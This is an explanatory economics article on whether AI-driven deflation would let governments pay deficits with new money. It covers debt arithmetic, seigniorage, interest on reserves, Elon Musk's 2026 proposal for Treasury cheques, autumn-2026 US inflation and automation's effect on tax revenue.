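# Would governments print money to pay their debts if AI pushed prices down? Public finance under automation and the historical record of monetisation

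## How governments pay for deficits, and what printing money means

Some technologists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will make goods so cheap that governments could pay their bills with newly created money without causing inflation. Elon Musk's 2026 proposal to pay households with new money is one version. If AI pushed prices down, would governments switch from borrowing to creating money, and how would that affect prices?

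A government can pay for its spending by taxing, by borrowing, or by having its central bank, the public institution that issues the currency, create money. It usually borrows by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a set sum on a set date with interest along the way. When spending exceeds revenue, the government runs a deficit. The primary deficit is the deficit minus interest payments on existing debt. Rich countries normally cover their deficits by selling bonds.

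Whether a government covers a deficit with bonds or new money affects prices. CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit*, a text on the economics of inflation, gives the usual explanation. People who buy government bonds have less left to spend, which offsets part of the government's extra spending. Printing money has no such offset, so total demand rises further. According to CORE Econ, governments resort to printing money when lenders hold back, either because they fear default or because the interest rate looks too low given expected inflation.

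### Debt, prices and growth

Economists measure a government's debt against gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output, since that output is roughly what the government can tax. Nominal GDP is the value in current money, so it grows when the country produces more and also when prices rise. The debt ratio changes each year by approximately this much:

change in debt/GDP = (interest rate − inflation − real growth) × debt/GDP + primary deficit − seigniorage

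Real growth is the growth of output after removing price changes. Seigniorage is the real resources a government gains by issuing new money. Both seigniorage and the primary deficit are measured here as shares of GDP. The equation is an accounting identity in which interest and the primary deficit add to the debt, new money pays for part of them, and inflation and real growth increase the GDP that the debt is divided by.

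The United States is a convenient example because its debt is close to one year's GDP. *A U.S. ‘debt spiral’ could start in coming years* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, expects the average interest rate on that debt to reach 3.4 percent in 2026. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that real growth will settle at 1.8 percent a year. If debt and GDP both start at 100, interest raises the debt to 103.4 after a year, leaving aside the primary deficit. With 2 percent inflation, GDP rises to about 103.8 and the debt ratio falls to 99.6 percent. If prices instead fall by 2 percent, GDP drops to about 99.8 and the ratio rises to 103.6 percent. The ratio is 4 percentage points higher in the second case, even though taxes and spending are the same.

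| Case | Interest rate | Inflation | Real growth | Yearly change in the debt ratio, before the primary deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild inflation | 3.4 | +2 | 1.8 | −0.4 points |
| Falling prices, same growth | 3.4 | −2 | 1.8 | +3.6 points |
| Falling prices, much faster growth | 3.4 | −2 | 5.8 | −0.4 points |
| Falling prices, all debt refinanced at zero interest | 0 | −2 | 1.8 | +0.2 points |

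Deflation (a falling price level) makes government debt more of a burden because bond repayments are fixed in dollars. After ten years of 2 percent deflation, the repayment of a 1,000-dollar bond buys what 1,224 dollars would have bought on the day of sale. After ten years of 2 percent inflation, it buys only 820 dollars' worth. Taxpayers lose the difference to bondholders under deflation and gain it from them under inflation. Households with fixed mortgages and firms with fixed loans are affected in the same way, while bonds that index their payments to prices avoid the effect.

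Some of this burden fades as old bonds mature. Their rates are fixed, but buyers who expect prices to fall will accept lower rates on new bonds, so the average rate gradually falls. It can't keep falling forever, because lenders can always hold cash, which pays zero. If prices fell by 5 percent a year and growth stayed at 1.8 percent, the debt ratio would rise by 3.2 points a year even if the whole debt were refinanced at zero.

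Real growth can fully offset the burden that falling prices add to debt, as in the table's third case, which is the one an optimist about AI has in mind. If prices fall because factories and offices produce far more with the same resources, nominal GDP may grow as fast as before, leaving the debt ratio unaffected. Because nominal GDP growth is what matters for the debt, a forecast of falling prices isn't enough to tell whether the burden will rise without a forecast for output as well.

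History gives some idea of how often output growth offsets the effect of falling prices on government debt. Using 150 years of records for 21 advanced economies, End, Tapsoba and colleagues (2015) found in *Deflation and Public Finances* that even mild deflation raised debt ratios by almost 2 percent of GDP a year on average, and by more when the economy was shrinking. Jalles and Afonso (2019) found a smaller effect in *The Fiscal Consequences of Deflation*, which covers 17 economies from 1870 to 1914: a 1 percent fall in prices went with a debt ratio 0.23 to 0.33 points higher. With growth and interest held constant, the equation gives about the same increase for a government that owes a quarter to a third of its GDP. Both results suggest that falling prices can harm the finances of indebted governments, though the sample includes no productivity boom of the size that AI optimists expect.

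Falling prices also widen the primary deficit, because tax receipts follow prices down fairly quickly, while salaries and benefits set in money terms adjust later. In a simulation for European countries, End and colleagues cut inflation by 2 percentage points in two successive years and found that the primary balance worsened by as much as 1 percent of GDP within a few years.

*An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) reports CBO estimates that interest rates 0.1 points higher would raise the US debt ratio by 0.8 points by 2035. If inflation were also 0.1 points higher, the ratio would fall by 0.5 points, because the increase in nominal GDP would outweigh the higher interest payments. Faster productivity growth would have a much larger effect, with an extra 0.5 points a year leaving the ratio 43 points lower by 2055.

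### What counts as printing money

The last term of the equation, seigniorage, is the revenue from creating money. People use "printing money" to describe several transactions that work differently.

In the simplest form of printing money, the central bank lends directly to the treasury (the finance ministry) by adding money to its account, which the treasury then spends. The central bank can also buy new bonds from the treasury on the day of issue. This has much the same effect, though a bond has a repayment date and an interest rate that somebody has to justify. In quantitative easing (QE), the central bank creates money to buy large amounts of bonds in the market from investors who already own them. Private buyers have then already put a price on the government's credit, although a buyer who expects to resell to the central bank within days has little reason to assess that credit carefully.

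Economists speak of monetisation, or monetary financing, when new central bank money pays for a deficit and there is no real intention to withdraw it later. The legal form of the financing can suggest monetisation but doesn't settle the question. A direct central bank loan that the treasury repays in three months is just a way to manage cash, while QE that the central bank never unwinds ends up as monetisation, whatever the bank called it at the start.

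The US central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed", let its holdings of securities shrink by $2.2 trillion between June 2022 and October 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a large part of its earlier buying proved reversible. It still owned about $4.4 trillion of treasury bonds in March 2026. In December 2025 it began buying again, in amounts meant to match the growing demand for cash and bank deposits at the Fed, but it had paused by September 2026, according to its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Matching purchases to the public's demand for money is different from matching them to the deficit, even if the bonds are identical.

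### Why interest on reserves turns printing into borrowing

A central bank creates the monetary base, which consists of cash in circulation and reserves, the deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Most new base money takes the form of reserves. The Fed has paid interest on reserves since October 2008, so creating them now adds to its interest costs.

Suppose the treasury wants to pay 100 dollars to a household. It borrows from the central bank, which records a claim of 100 on the treasury and adds 100 to the treasury's account. The treasury then orders the payment. The central bank moves the 100 to the reserve account of the household's bank, and that bank adds 100 to the household's deposit. Alternatively, the treasury sells a short-term bond to the same bank and pays the household out of the proceeds. Once the payments have gone through, the books look like this:

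| | The bank buys a short-term bond | The central bank creates the money |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Owns a deposit of 100 | Owns a deposit of 100 |
| Commercial bank | Owns a bond of 100, owes the deposit | Owns reserves of 100, owes the deposit |
| Central bank | No change | Owns a claim of 100 on the treasury, owes reserves of 100 |
| Treasury | Owes 100 to the bank | Owes 100 to the central bank |
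| Treasury and central bank together | Owe 100 to the bank | Owe 100 to the bank |

The treasury's debt to the central bank cancels out within the public sector, because the central bank passes its profits back to the treasury. That leaves a debt to a commercial bank, and the only remaining question is the interest on it. The Fed paid 3.65 percent on reserve balances in July 2026, according to FRED's data series *Interest Rate on Reserve Balances (IORB Rate) (IORB)*. The Federal Reserve's *Interest on Reserve Balances (IORB) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that this rate stays close to the return on short-term treasury securities, so the state has borrowed overnight at about the market rate.

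QE has the same structure. The Fed swaps reserves for bonds "dollar-for-dollar", so the public holds as large a claim on the government as before. But the swap replaces a bond that fixed the government's interest cost for ten or thirty years with a shorter-term claim, a deposit whose rate can change at the Fed's next meeting. When the Fed raised rates to fight inflation, its income turned negative in late 2022. By March 2026 it had accumulated $244 billion of losses, which it must recover from later profits before it resumes its usual remittances to the treasury.

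Some critics want Congress to end these payments. The Daily Signal's *Congress Must Use Reconciliation to End the Fed's Interest on Reserve Payments* (2026), an opinion article, puts them at $186 billion in fiscal 2024 and $148 billion in fiscal 2025. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) puts them at 10 percent of the federal deficit. The Fed replies that ending them would save taxpayers nothing, because banks would hold Treasury securities instead and collect interest on those. To some critics the Fed seems to be dodging the accounting question, but its reply holds as long as banks remain free to choose what they hold.

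If the central bank stopped paying interest on reserves, the overnight interest rate would fall to about zero. Banks as a group can't get rid of reserves, because a bank that lends them out only moves them to another bank, so every bank would offer them to the others at any rate above zero. Borio, Disyatat and Zabai (2016), in *Helicopter money*, based their case against "helicopter money", meaning new central bank money that goes straight to the public, on this point. They argued that the gains its supporters promise require the central bank to give up interest rate policy forever. If it pays interest instead, the gain over ordinary borrowing mostly disappears, a point that VoxEU's *The true costs of helicopter money* credits to the economist Narayana Kocherlakota.

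The government can get around this by forcing banks to hold some reserves that earn nothing, while still paying interest on the rest. A reply to Borio and colleagues from the Institute for New Economic Thinking accepts that such a rule is in effect a tax on bank lending, equal to the amount of new money times the market interest rate, and that in the long run it burdens the private sector as much as debt would. The reply still defends the policy as a stimulus, which may be right for an economy in a slump.

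Paying households in banknotes doesn't help much either. People keep the notes they want and deposit the rest, and banks exchange the surplus for reserves at the central bank, as the Lowy Institute's *Helicopter money is not what you think* explains. Only the notes people keep are free finance for the government.

Whether the new money is permanent matters for the same reason. If the central bank will later sell its bonds and withdraw the money, the government has borrowed and will need taxes to repay. If the money stays in circulation and earns no interest, the government never has to repay, but people who already hold as much money as they want will try to spend the extra. Equitable Growth's *The Intellectual Industry of Manufacturing Objections to Helicopter Money/Social Credit* quotes former Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's argument that prices must eventually rise, because otherwise a central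 bank could buy unlimited goods and assets with new money, which is impossible. The argument doesn't establish when prices would rise or by how much, which a finance minister would want to know.

### How much new money an economy can absorb

The usual tool for the amount is the quantity equation:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is nominal GDP divided by the stock of money, or how often a unit of money gets spent in a year. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without an assumption about velocity. The sound part of the technologists' case is that if velocity holds steady and output grows by 5 percent, the money stock can grow by 5 percent with no change in prices.

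There is little room for this, though, because the stock of money that pays no interest is small. Seigniorage as a share of GDP equals the growth rate of base money times the ratio of base money to GDP. In March 2026 there were $2,395 billion of Federal Reserve notes outstanding, about 7.6 percent of US GDP. They had grown by $36 billion in six months, an annual rate of about 0.2 percent of GDP. CBO (2026) projects a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP. If prices and velocity held steady, output would have to grow by a third every year for new notes to cover that deficit.

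Deflation would slightly increase what a government can raise by issuing notes. Suppose AI would otherwise lower prices by 2 percent a year, and the central bank issues enough notes to hold them level. With notes in circulation equal to 7.6 percent of GDP, the extra gain is 2 percent of that, or 0.15 percent of GDP a year. People might hold more cash if they expected its value to rise, which would increase the gain somewhat. Including bank reserves would more than double the base, but banks hold $3 trillion of reserves partly because they earn interest.

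A government that wants more revenue from printing money (seigniorage) can get it for a while through the inflation tax. Prices rise, the money people hold loses value, and the government gains the purchasing power they lose. CORE Econ gives Bolivia as the extreme example, with seigniorage of 15.8 percent of GDP and inflation of 1,281 percent in 1984.

Velocity can also change a lot, which makes the money stock a poor guide to inflation. Milton Friedman held that inflation can come only from money growing faster than output. CORE Econ objects that the US monetary base more than doubled between 2007 and 2009, and more than doubled again by 2014, while inflation averaged 2.0 percent. Banks kept the new reserves, and households mostly spend bank deposits, which depend on lending. Causation can also run from prices to money. When prices rise, people need more money for the same purchases, and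 a central bank that wants to hold its interest rate has to supply it. Both objections are fair against a mechanical reading of Friedman, but they are weaker against Bernanke's argument, which concerns money that the central bank neither pays interest on nor takes back.

### Fiscal dominance

Whether the money is later withdrawn depends on who controls monetary policy. Under fiscal dominance, the central bank sets policy to keep the government solvent or its borrowing cheap rather than to control inflation. The temptation to keep interest rates low grows with the debt. When debt is 100 percent of GDP, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates eventually costs the treasury 1 percent of GDP a year. The same rise immediately costs the Fed about $30 billion a year on $3 trillion of reserves.

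*Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation* (Ma, 2026) reports one economist's view that the Fed is steering bond yields because the government's debt is precarious. The economist Robin Brooks made a related case in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* (Brooks, 2026), after the treasury announced unusual purchases of its own bonds in the summer and investors began to fear official caps on yields. But the Fed raised its policy rate in September, after staff had put August inflation at 3.8 percent. In October it held the rate at 3¾ to 4 percent and promised to restore price stability (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). A central bank that cared only about the treasury's interest bill would be unlikely to do that. Brooks argues, however, that tough talk about inflation also calms the investors who buy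 long-term bonds, and so keeps the government's borrowing costs down.

A central bank's motive is hard to infer from a single rate decision, and falling prices would make it harder. In a deflation, a central bank that wants stable prices and a treasury that wants to borrow cheaply would both choose low interest rates and large bond purchases. They would want different policies only once prices started to rise.

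## Elon Musk's 2026 proposal to pay households with new money

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has argued since late 2025 that AI and robots will raise output so fast that prices will fall. Since April 2026 he has also argued that the federal government should send households money. He has made these arguments in brief remarks in podcasts, interviews and posts on the social network X, and the versions don't always agree.

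### From a forecast about debt to federal cheques

Musk first applied the argument to government debt, in a podcast interview that aired at the end of November 2025. He said AI and robotics were more or less the only thing that could solve the US debt crisis. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’…*, reports his reasoning that output would outgrow the money supply, prices would fall, interest rates would go to zero, and the debt would become a smaller problem. Musk guessed that output growth would overtake inflation, or money growth (he treated the two as the same), within three years.

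Two steps in Musk's argument are doubtful. Zero interest rates alone wouldn't fix the debt, because with falling prices and ordinary growth the debt ratio would still rise slowly, a problem Fortune (2026) also raised in February. In his scenario, the extra output would lower the debt ratio, but falling prices would offset part of that.

He also said that the government "simply won't be able to increase the money supply" as fast as output. It is hard to see why not. A Fortune article (2025) quotes Ben Bernanke's argument that the US government can lower the value of a dollar by putting more dollars into circulation, or even by credibly threatening to. If the money supply grew more slowly than output for years, it would be because the central bank allowed it.

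In a post on X on 16 April 2026 (reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*), Musk called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He said this would not cause inflation because AI and robotics would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". The older idea of a universal basic income would pay everyone enough to prevent extreme poverty. In *The Abundance Paradigm*, a sympathetic account, Brown (2026) takes Musk to mean an income that lets ordinary people live well while machines do most of the work.

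By June Musk was proposing the cheques as a remedy for falling prices as well as for unemployment. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) quotes a post in which he said it would be better "just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". His reason, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*, was that "we will desperately be fighting deflation". In July he told The Economist that the treasury should "issue people checks" if AI removes most of the need for human work, and *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) reported the remark to American readers in September. None of these statements gave an amount, a source of funds or a timetable.

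Musk also made a more extreme forecast that summer, that money would stop mattering. He claimed that robots will eventually "run out of things to do for humans" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*), and he said in the interview with The Economist that "Money won't matter in 2036" (Oluka, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*). If that came true, the cheques would be pointless, since nobody would need money to get goods. The proposal only makes sense for the years before then, when goods are plentiful but still have prices.

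Musk also doesn't specify in his posts who would create the money. If the treasury sells bonds to the public and mails out the proceeds, it creates no new money and adds to the debt that Musk worried about in 2025. His remarks about the money supply suggest that he means new central bank money, which is the only one of the two options that would fund the payments without taxes or borrowing.

### The argument in its strongest form

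The quantity equation turns Musk's remarks into something one can check. In yearly growth rates it is approximately:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

Suppose the velocity of money stays constant and robots raise output by 10 percent a year. If the stock of money doesn't grow, prices must fall by roughly 10 percent a year, which would ruin many people with fixed debts. If it also grows by 10 percent a year, prices stay level. Somebody has to receive the new money first, and that might as well be households that have lost their wages. On this reading, the government would have to issue the money anyway to prevent deflation, so the cheques cost taxpayers nothing.

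The Henry George School's *What Would Henry George Say?*, a commentary on the April posts, grants that the point has some theoretical merit, because inflation generally comes from too much purchasing power for the goods available. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* objects that Musk treats prices as a simple ratio of goods to money.

That objection is right about what households would experience, but weaker as a claim about average inflation. Robots may make clothes and software nearly free, but the amount of land in Manhattan will stay the same. People who receive cheques and spend less on clothes will bid more for flats, so rents will rise while clothes get cheaper. The average price level can stay flat, in line with the equation, but a household that spends half its income on rent may be no better off.

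### How much the new money could pay for

The equation gives the rate at which money can grow without changing the price level. The revenue this brings the government depends on the existing stock of money, and Federal Reserve notes amount to only 7.6 percent of GDP. If output grows by 10 percent a year and velocity stays constant, the Fed can issue new notes worth 0.76 percent of GDP without raising prices. With GDP at roughly $31.5 trillion, that is about $240 billion a year.

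A payment of $1,000 a month to every adult would be below the federal poverty line for someone living alone. For about 270 million adults, it would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or 10.3 percent of GDP. That is nearly half of the $7 trillion that the federal government spent in fiscal 2025, by Barrington's figure. The new notes would pay each adult $74 a month.

The table repeats the calculation for three growth rates. The lowest, 4.3 percent, is the annual rate at which the US economy grew in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Inflation remains uncomfortably high despite a retreat in gas prices* (Rugaber, 2026). The last two columns use M2, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits and equals roughly 70 percent of GDP.

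| Output growth a year | New notes, share of GDP | Per adult, per month | New M2, share of GDP | Per adult, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 0.33% | $32 | 3.0% | $290 |
| 10% | 0.76% | $74 | 7.0% | $680 |
| 30% | 2.3% | $222 | 21% | $2,040 |

Paying the $1,000 with new notes alone would require output to grow by about 135 percent a year. The government would also first have to cover its existing primary deficit, which is more than three times what issuing notes would raise at 10 percent growth.

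In Musk's favour, a fixed payment takes a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows. If output grew by 10 percent a year at stable prices, issuing new banknotes would cover $1,000 a month after about 27 years. By then output per adult would be near $1.6 million a year, and the payment would be less than 1 percent of that. New notes could therefore fund a subsistence income in a very rich country. They would never cover a payment that rose in line with other incomes, because its share of GDP would stay the same. Cash may also fall out of use as payments go digital, which would reduce the revenue from issuing notes.

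The M2 columns show much larger amounts. At 15 percent growth, the new money would cover the whole $1,000. But the state doesn't currently receive that money. Most of M2 consists of deposits at commercial banks, and banks create deposits when they lend. A bank that grants a $300,000 mortgage credits the borrower's account with $300,000 of new money. Deposits disappear as people repay loans, so M2 normally grows because new lending exceeds repayment. The money goes to home buyers and firms, and the banks earn the interest.

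If output grows by 10 percent and the government mails out new money worth 7 percent of GDP, the cheques alone raise M2 by 10 percent as recipients deposit them. That is as much as M2 can grow without raising prices. If bank lending adds another 10 percent, M2 grows by 20 percent and prices rise by about 10 percent.

The government can prevent this only by stopping banks from creating net new deposits. It could, for example, require them to hold one dollar of reserves for every new dollar of deposits, an old idea called full-reserve banking. Borrowers would then depend on people willing to lend their existing savings. These borrowers would include companies that want to finance the data centres and robot factories needed for the output growth Musk expects.

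The central bank would also have to pay no interest on the reserves, or the state would again be borrowing from the banks at the market rate. Banks would pass the loss on to depositors through fees or lower interest rates. People now hold M2 worth 70 percent of GDP partly because savings accounts and money market funds pay interest, so they would move some of it into treasury bills or shares. The 7 percent is therefore an upper limit, and much of it amounts to a tax on people with bank accounts.

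### Replies to the proposal

Karl Widerquist is a philosopher who has advocated a basic income for decades. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he agrees with Musk that automation makes a generous income more affordable every year and that a government cheque is the right way to deliver it. But he calls Musk's claim about inflation naive and "wishful thinking", because output may grow faster than the money supply in some years but nobody can count on this every year. He argues that the government will eventually have to restrain spending by richer people, and that well-targeted taxes are the best tool for that.

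The arithmetic supports him, because a government can keep raising revenue by creating money without causing inflation only while output keeps growing. If output jumps by 50 percent and then levels off, further money creation would cause inflation, but the monthly cheques would continue.

With the economist Jack Rossbach, Widerquist also estimates a much lower cost, 2.67 percent of US GDP, for a basic income just large enough to end official poverty. Half a century ago it would have cost over 9 percent. The 2.67 percent must be a net cost, which leaves out the money that better-off people receive and pay back in tax. Even so, output would have to grow by about 35 percent a year for new notes to cover it. His plan works at ordinary growth rates because it relies on taxes, which Musk's posts don't mention.

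The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal rejects the idea. In remarks reported by Business Today, he says Musk wrongly assumes that consumer wants are finite. If they were, Sanyal argues, the twenty-first century should have neither jobs nor inflation, because the world long ago passed anything the richest person of 1800 could have imagined. He adds that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it.

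Sanyal's first point weakens Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036, because that forecast depends on people running out of wants. It has little effect on the April post's argument, since output can keep pace with money however much people want. As for bankruptcy, a government whose debts are all in its own currency can always pay them. If it prints too much, it causes inflation, and default in the usual sense is less likely.

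The libertarian magazine Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but objects to the payments. It argues that unconditional cash leads people to work less, and that Musk would be paying them to stay home just when they needed to find new jobs. Working less would also reduce output, and so the amount of new money the government could issue without causing inflation. If machines did nearly all the work, the loss of output would be small, but it could be large during the long transition before then.

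Politics may explain the proposal's appeal better than economics does. Rogelberg quotes Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, who worries that the people who gain from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Creating new money seems to avoid asking them to pay, but it gives households more claims on output without adding to output. Somebody still has to give up purchasing power, whether through taxes, inflation or lost interest on bank deposits.

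### Why productivity can lower prices, and why spending comes first

All of this assumes that AI lowers prices. A firm's labour cost per unit is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. If wages rise by 4 percent and output per hour by 2.6 percent, labour cost per unit rises by about 1.4 percent. The 2.6 percent figure is the average yearly growth of US business productivity over the past couple of years, according to a March 2026 speech published by the Philadelphia Fed. If AI raised productivity growth to 6 percent with the same wage growth, labour cost per unit would fall by about 2 percent a year.

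The saving reaches customers only if firms pass it on. Competition usually forces them to do so eventually, but they may keep it as profit for some time, and if AI makes labour more valuable, workers will bargain for part of it. Pringle notes that most investors and economists who expect AI to affect prices therefore predict disinflation, a slower rise in prices, rather than the deflation Musk predicts. Rising productivity has caused deflation before, notably in the United States in the late nineteenth century, but under a different monetary system.

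Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, held the best-known version of the disinflation view. Before he took office, he argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow the Fed to lower interest rates. According to a Newsquawk headline, he estimated that investment in AI would raise demand by a few tenths of a percent and that the effect on supply "could be considerably bigger". InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'* quotes David Doyle, an economist at the Macquarie Group, who likewise concludes from Warsh's confirmation hearing that inflation should fall if supply grows faster than demand.

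Krugman replied in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates* while Warsh was still the nominee. He accepted that AI could reduce production costs and, other things equal, inflation. He disagreed mostly about timing. Firms have to build data centres before the centres can raise productivity, so the spending comes years before the extra output. He pointed to soaring electricity prices and to memory chips, whose prices had roughly tripled because data centres were buying them up.

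Krugman's historical comparison is the technology boom of the 1990s, which brought a burst of productivity. Telecoms companies led a large rise in business investment, and interest rates had to stay fairly high to prevent overheating. Alan Greenspan, then Fed chairman, didn't raise rates despite low unemployment, but his only cut was an emergency one during a financial crisis. Krugman adds that impressive technology doesn't always show up in the aggregate figures. Smartphones changed daily life after 2007 but had no visible effect on US productivity growth.

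Doyle argued from the investor's side that higher productivity and profits have historically set off a surge in investment. That surge raises the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If he and Krugman are right, an AI boom would bring higher interest rates, contrary to Musk's forecast that they will go to zero.

In March 2026, economists at Deutsche Bank asked three AI models how AI would affect inflation (Lichtenberg 2026, *Deutsche Bank asked AI if it's true that AI will solve…*). All three rated a minimal effect most likely over one year. They gave a 20 to 40 percent chance that AI would raise inflation, citing the investment boom, and a 5 percent chance that it would lower it meaningfully. The bank's economists observed that the models had learned from economists' writing, so the exercise is better evidence of what economists think than of what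 prices will do.

### US prices in autumn 2026

Prices have so far moved in the direction Krugman expected. Consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier on the Fed's preferred measure, up from 3.6 percent in September. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, reached 3.3 percent, its highest in three years. Output was also growing quickly, as Musk's argument calls for, with business investment rising at an annual rate of 16.1 percent in the third quarter. But spending grew faster than output.

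AI's effect on prices is clearest in the goods that technology normally makes cheaper. Data-centre building has pushed up the cost of chips, copper and power equipment, according to *As higher prices seep into broader economy, Fed officials consider faster hikes* (Rugaber, 2026). Between September and October, smartphone prices rose by 1.4 percent, the largest monthly increase on record, while computer prices rose by 0.5 percent and television prices by 3.3 percent.

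AI was only one cause of the rise in prices. The Iran war had raised oil prices, and tariffs had raised the cost of imports. Beef, car insurance and video streaming were also getting more expensive, for reasons that had little to do with energy or data centres. Lorie Logan, president of the Dallas Fed, said that surging demand for chips has little effect on the prices of doctors' visits, childcare, restaurant meals and hotels. She expected the pressure from energy and manufactured goods to ease but the broader trend to persist.

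These services matter for Musk's forecast because they take up a large part of household spending and still need workers on site. AI would have to make either these services or everything else much cheaper before the general price level could fall. Musk's forecast runs until late 2028, so one autumn can't refute it, but prices rose faster than the Fed wanted in the first of the forecast's three years.

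Fed officials responded by preparing more interest rate rises after September's, which was the first in three years. In November Logan backed two further quarter-point rises. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, said the Fed should consider a half-point rise if core prices went up by 0.3 percent or more in October, and Rugaber (2026), in *Inflation runs hotter than expected*, reported a 0.3 percent increase. By late November economists expected a rate rise at the meeting of 8 and 9 December.

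Warsh's emphasis had shifted by then. His August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to the AI buildout. He left open whether and when AI would raise productivity across the economy. He also asked how much of the gain would go to consumers and how much to owners of scarce assets, such as chipmakers and energy producers. He noted that the profits of large listed companies had grown by more than 20 percent in a year.

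The Fed now has a task force on the subject (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). One of its three leaders is the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Lichtenberg names as a prominent believer in AI disinflation. Warsh has said that the task force's recommendations will not affect current rate decisions. At its conference in November he spoke of growth "substantially higher than the long-run average" and of the risk of job losses or a fall in share prices. Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) reports that he didn't mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for part of it.

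### What a central bank would do about falling prices

Even if AI eventually does what Musk expects, the Fed would still aim for 2 percent inflation, a target Warsh called "firm" and "fixed" at Jackson Hole. If cheap AI services began to pull inflation down towards minus 2 percent, the Fed would cut its interest rate, people and firms would borrow more, and banks would create deposits as they lent. Spending would rise until inflation was back near the target. Prices of the things AI makes would still fall, but increases in other prices and wages would offset this.

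Ordinary lending would therefore supply the money that an abundant economy needs, without any cheques. If the treasury also sent cheques, total spending would overshoot and the Fed would raise interest rates to bring it back down. The people receiving the cheques would spend more, and private borrowers would spend less. The 2 percent inflation target adds a little to what the government could raise. With output growing by 10 percent, notes could grow by about 12 percent, which yields 0.9 percent of GDP instead of 0.76 percent.

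The case for the cheques is stronger when interest rates are already at zero and the Fed can't cut them much further. A productivity boom makes that unlikely, because firms want to invest and people who expect to be richer want to borrow. Rates could still fall to zero if AI destroyed incomes faster than it created demand. Lichtenberg describes a scenario of this kind by the research firm Citrini. In it, AI inflates output on paper, but layoffs cut household spending and machines buy no discretionary goods, so unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and share prices fall by 38 percent.

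In such a slump, prices would fall because people couldn't afford what the robots made. Musk's fear of deflation would then be justified, and giving households new money would raise spending with little risk of inflation. The safe amount would depend on how far spending had dropped, regardless of how much the robots could produce. Once households were spending again and inflation was back at 2 percent, the Fed would need to raise interest rates. To do that, it would have to withdraw the extra money or pay banks interest to hold it, and either would leave the government with something very close to ordinary debt.

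## What automation does to tax receipts

Musk's cheques would go to households that lose their wages to AI. The treasury would lose money too, because the United States raises most of its revenue from people's pay. If automation shrank this revenue faster than economic growth replaced it, the government would have to borrow more and would be more tempted to create money. Several groups of economists estimated automation's effect on revenue in 2026, and they disagree even about its direction.

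### Where the revenue comes from

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, projected federal revenue of 17.5 percent of GDP for fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

| Source of revenue | 2026, billions of dollars | 2026, share of GDP | 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,751 | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,826 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Corporate income tax | 404 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
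| Customs duties | 418 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Other | 197 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Total | 5,596 | 17.5% | 17.8% |

Payroll taxes are charged on wages and fund Social Security, the public pension, and part of Medicare, the health programme for older people. Together with the individual income tax, they bring in 82 percent of federal receipts. People also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and small-business profits, but wages are the largest part of the income tax base.

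Spending would come to 23.3 percent of GDP, leaving a deficit of 5.8 percent. CBO expected the deficit to reach 6.7 percent by 2036, mostly because interest costs would rise from 3.3 to 4.6 percent of GDP. It expected debt to reach 120 percent of GDP by the same year. CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, extends the debt projection in *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) to 144 percent after twenty years and 175 percent in 2056. It also projects that the average interest rate on the debt will overtake nominal GDP growth later in the decade, after which the debt ratio would rise even if the government balanced its budget before interest.

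CBO's projections already assume that AI will raise output by 1 percent by 2036 (Fortune, 2026), so the models below estimate what would happen if AI raised it by more.

### Why a shift from wages to profits costs revenue

CBO puts wages and salaries at 42 percent of US GDP and domestic corporate profits at 11.1 percent. As a rough comparison of receipts to income, payroll taxes alone bring in about 14 cents per dollar of wages, and workers pay income tax on top of that. The corporate tax brings in about 12 cents per dollar of profit, although the legal rate is 21 percent. Deductions explain part of the gap, and many firms owe no corporate tax because their owners report the profits on their own tax returns.

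Shareholders also owe tax, but at lower rates and often much later. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal rate is 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains and 37 percent on wages, and much of the capital is in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which have special tax protection. Owners pay capital gains tax only when they sell. If an owner dies first, the heirs count their gain from the asset's value at death, and no one pays income tax on the earlier gain.

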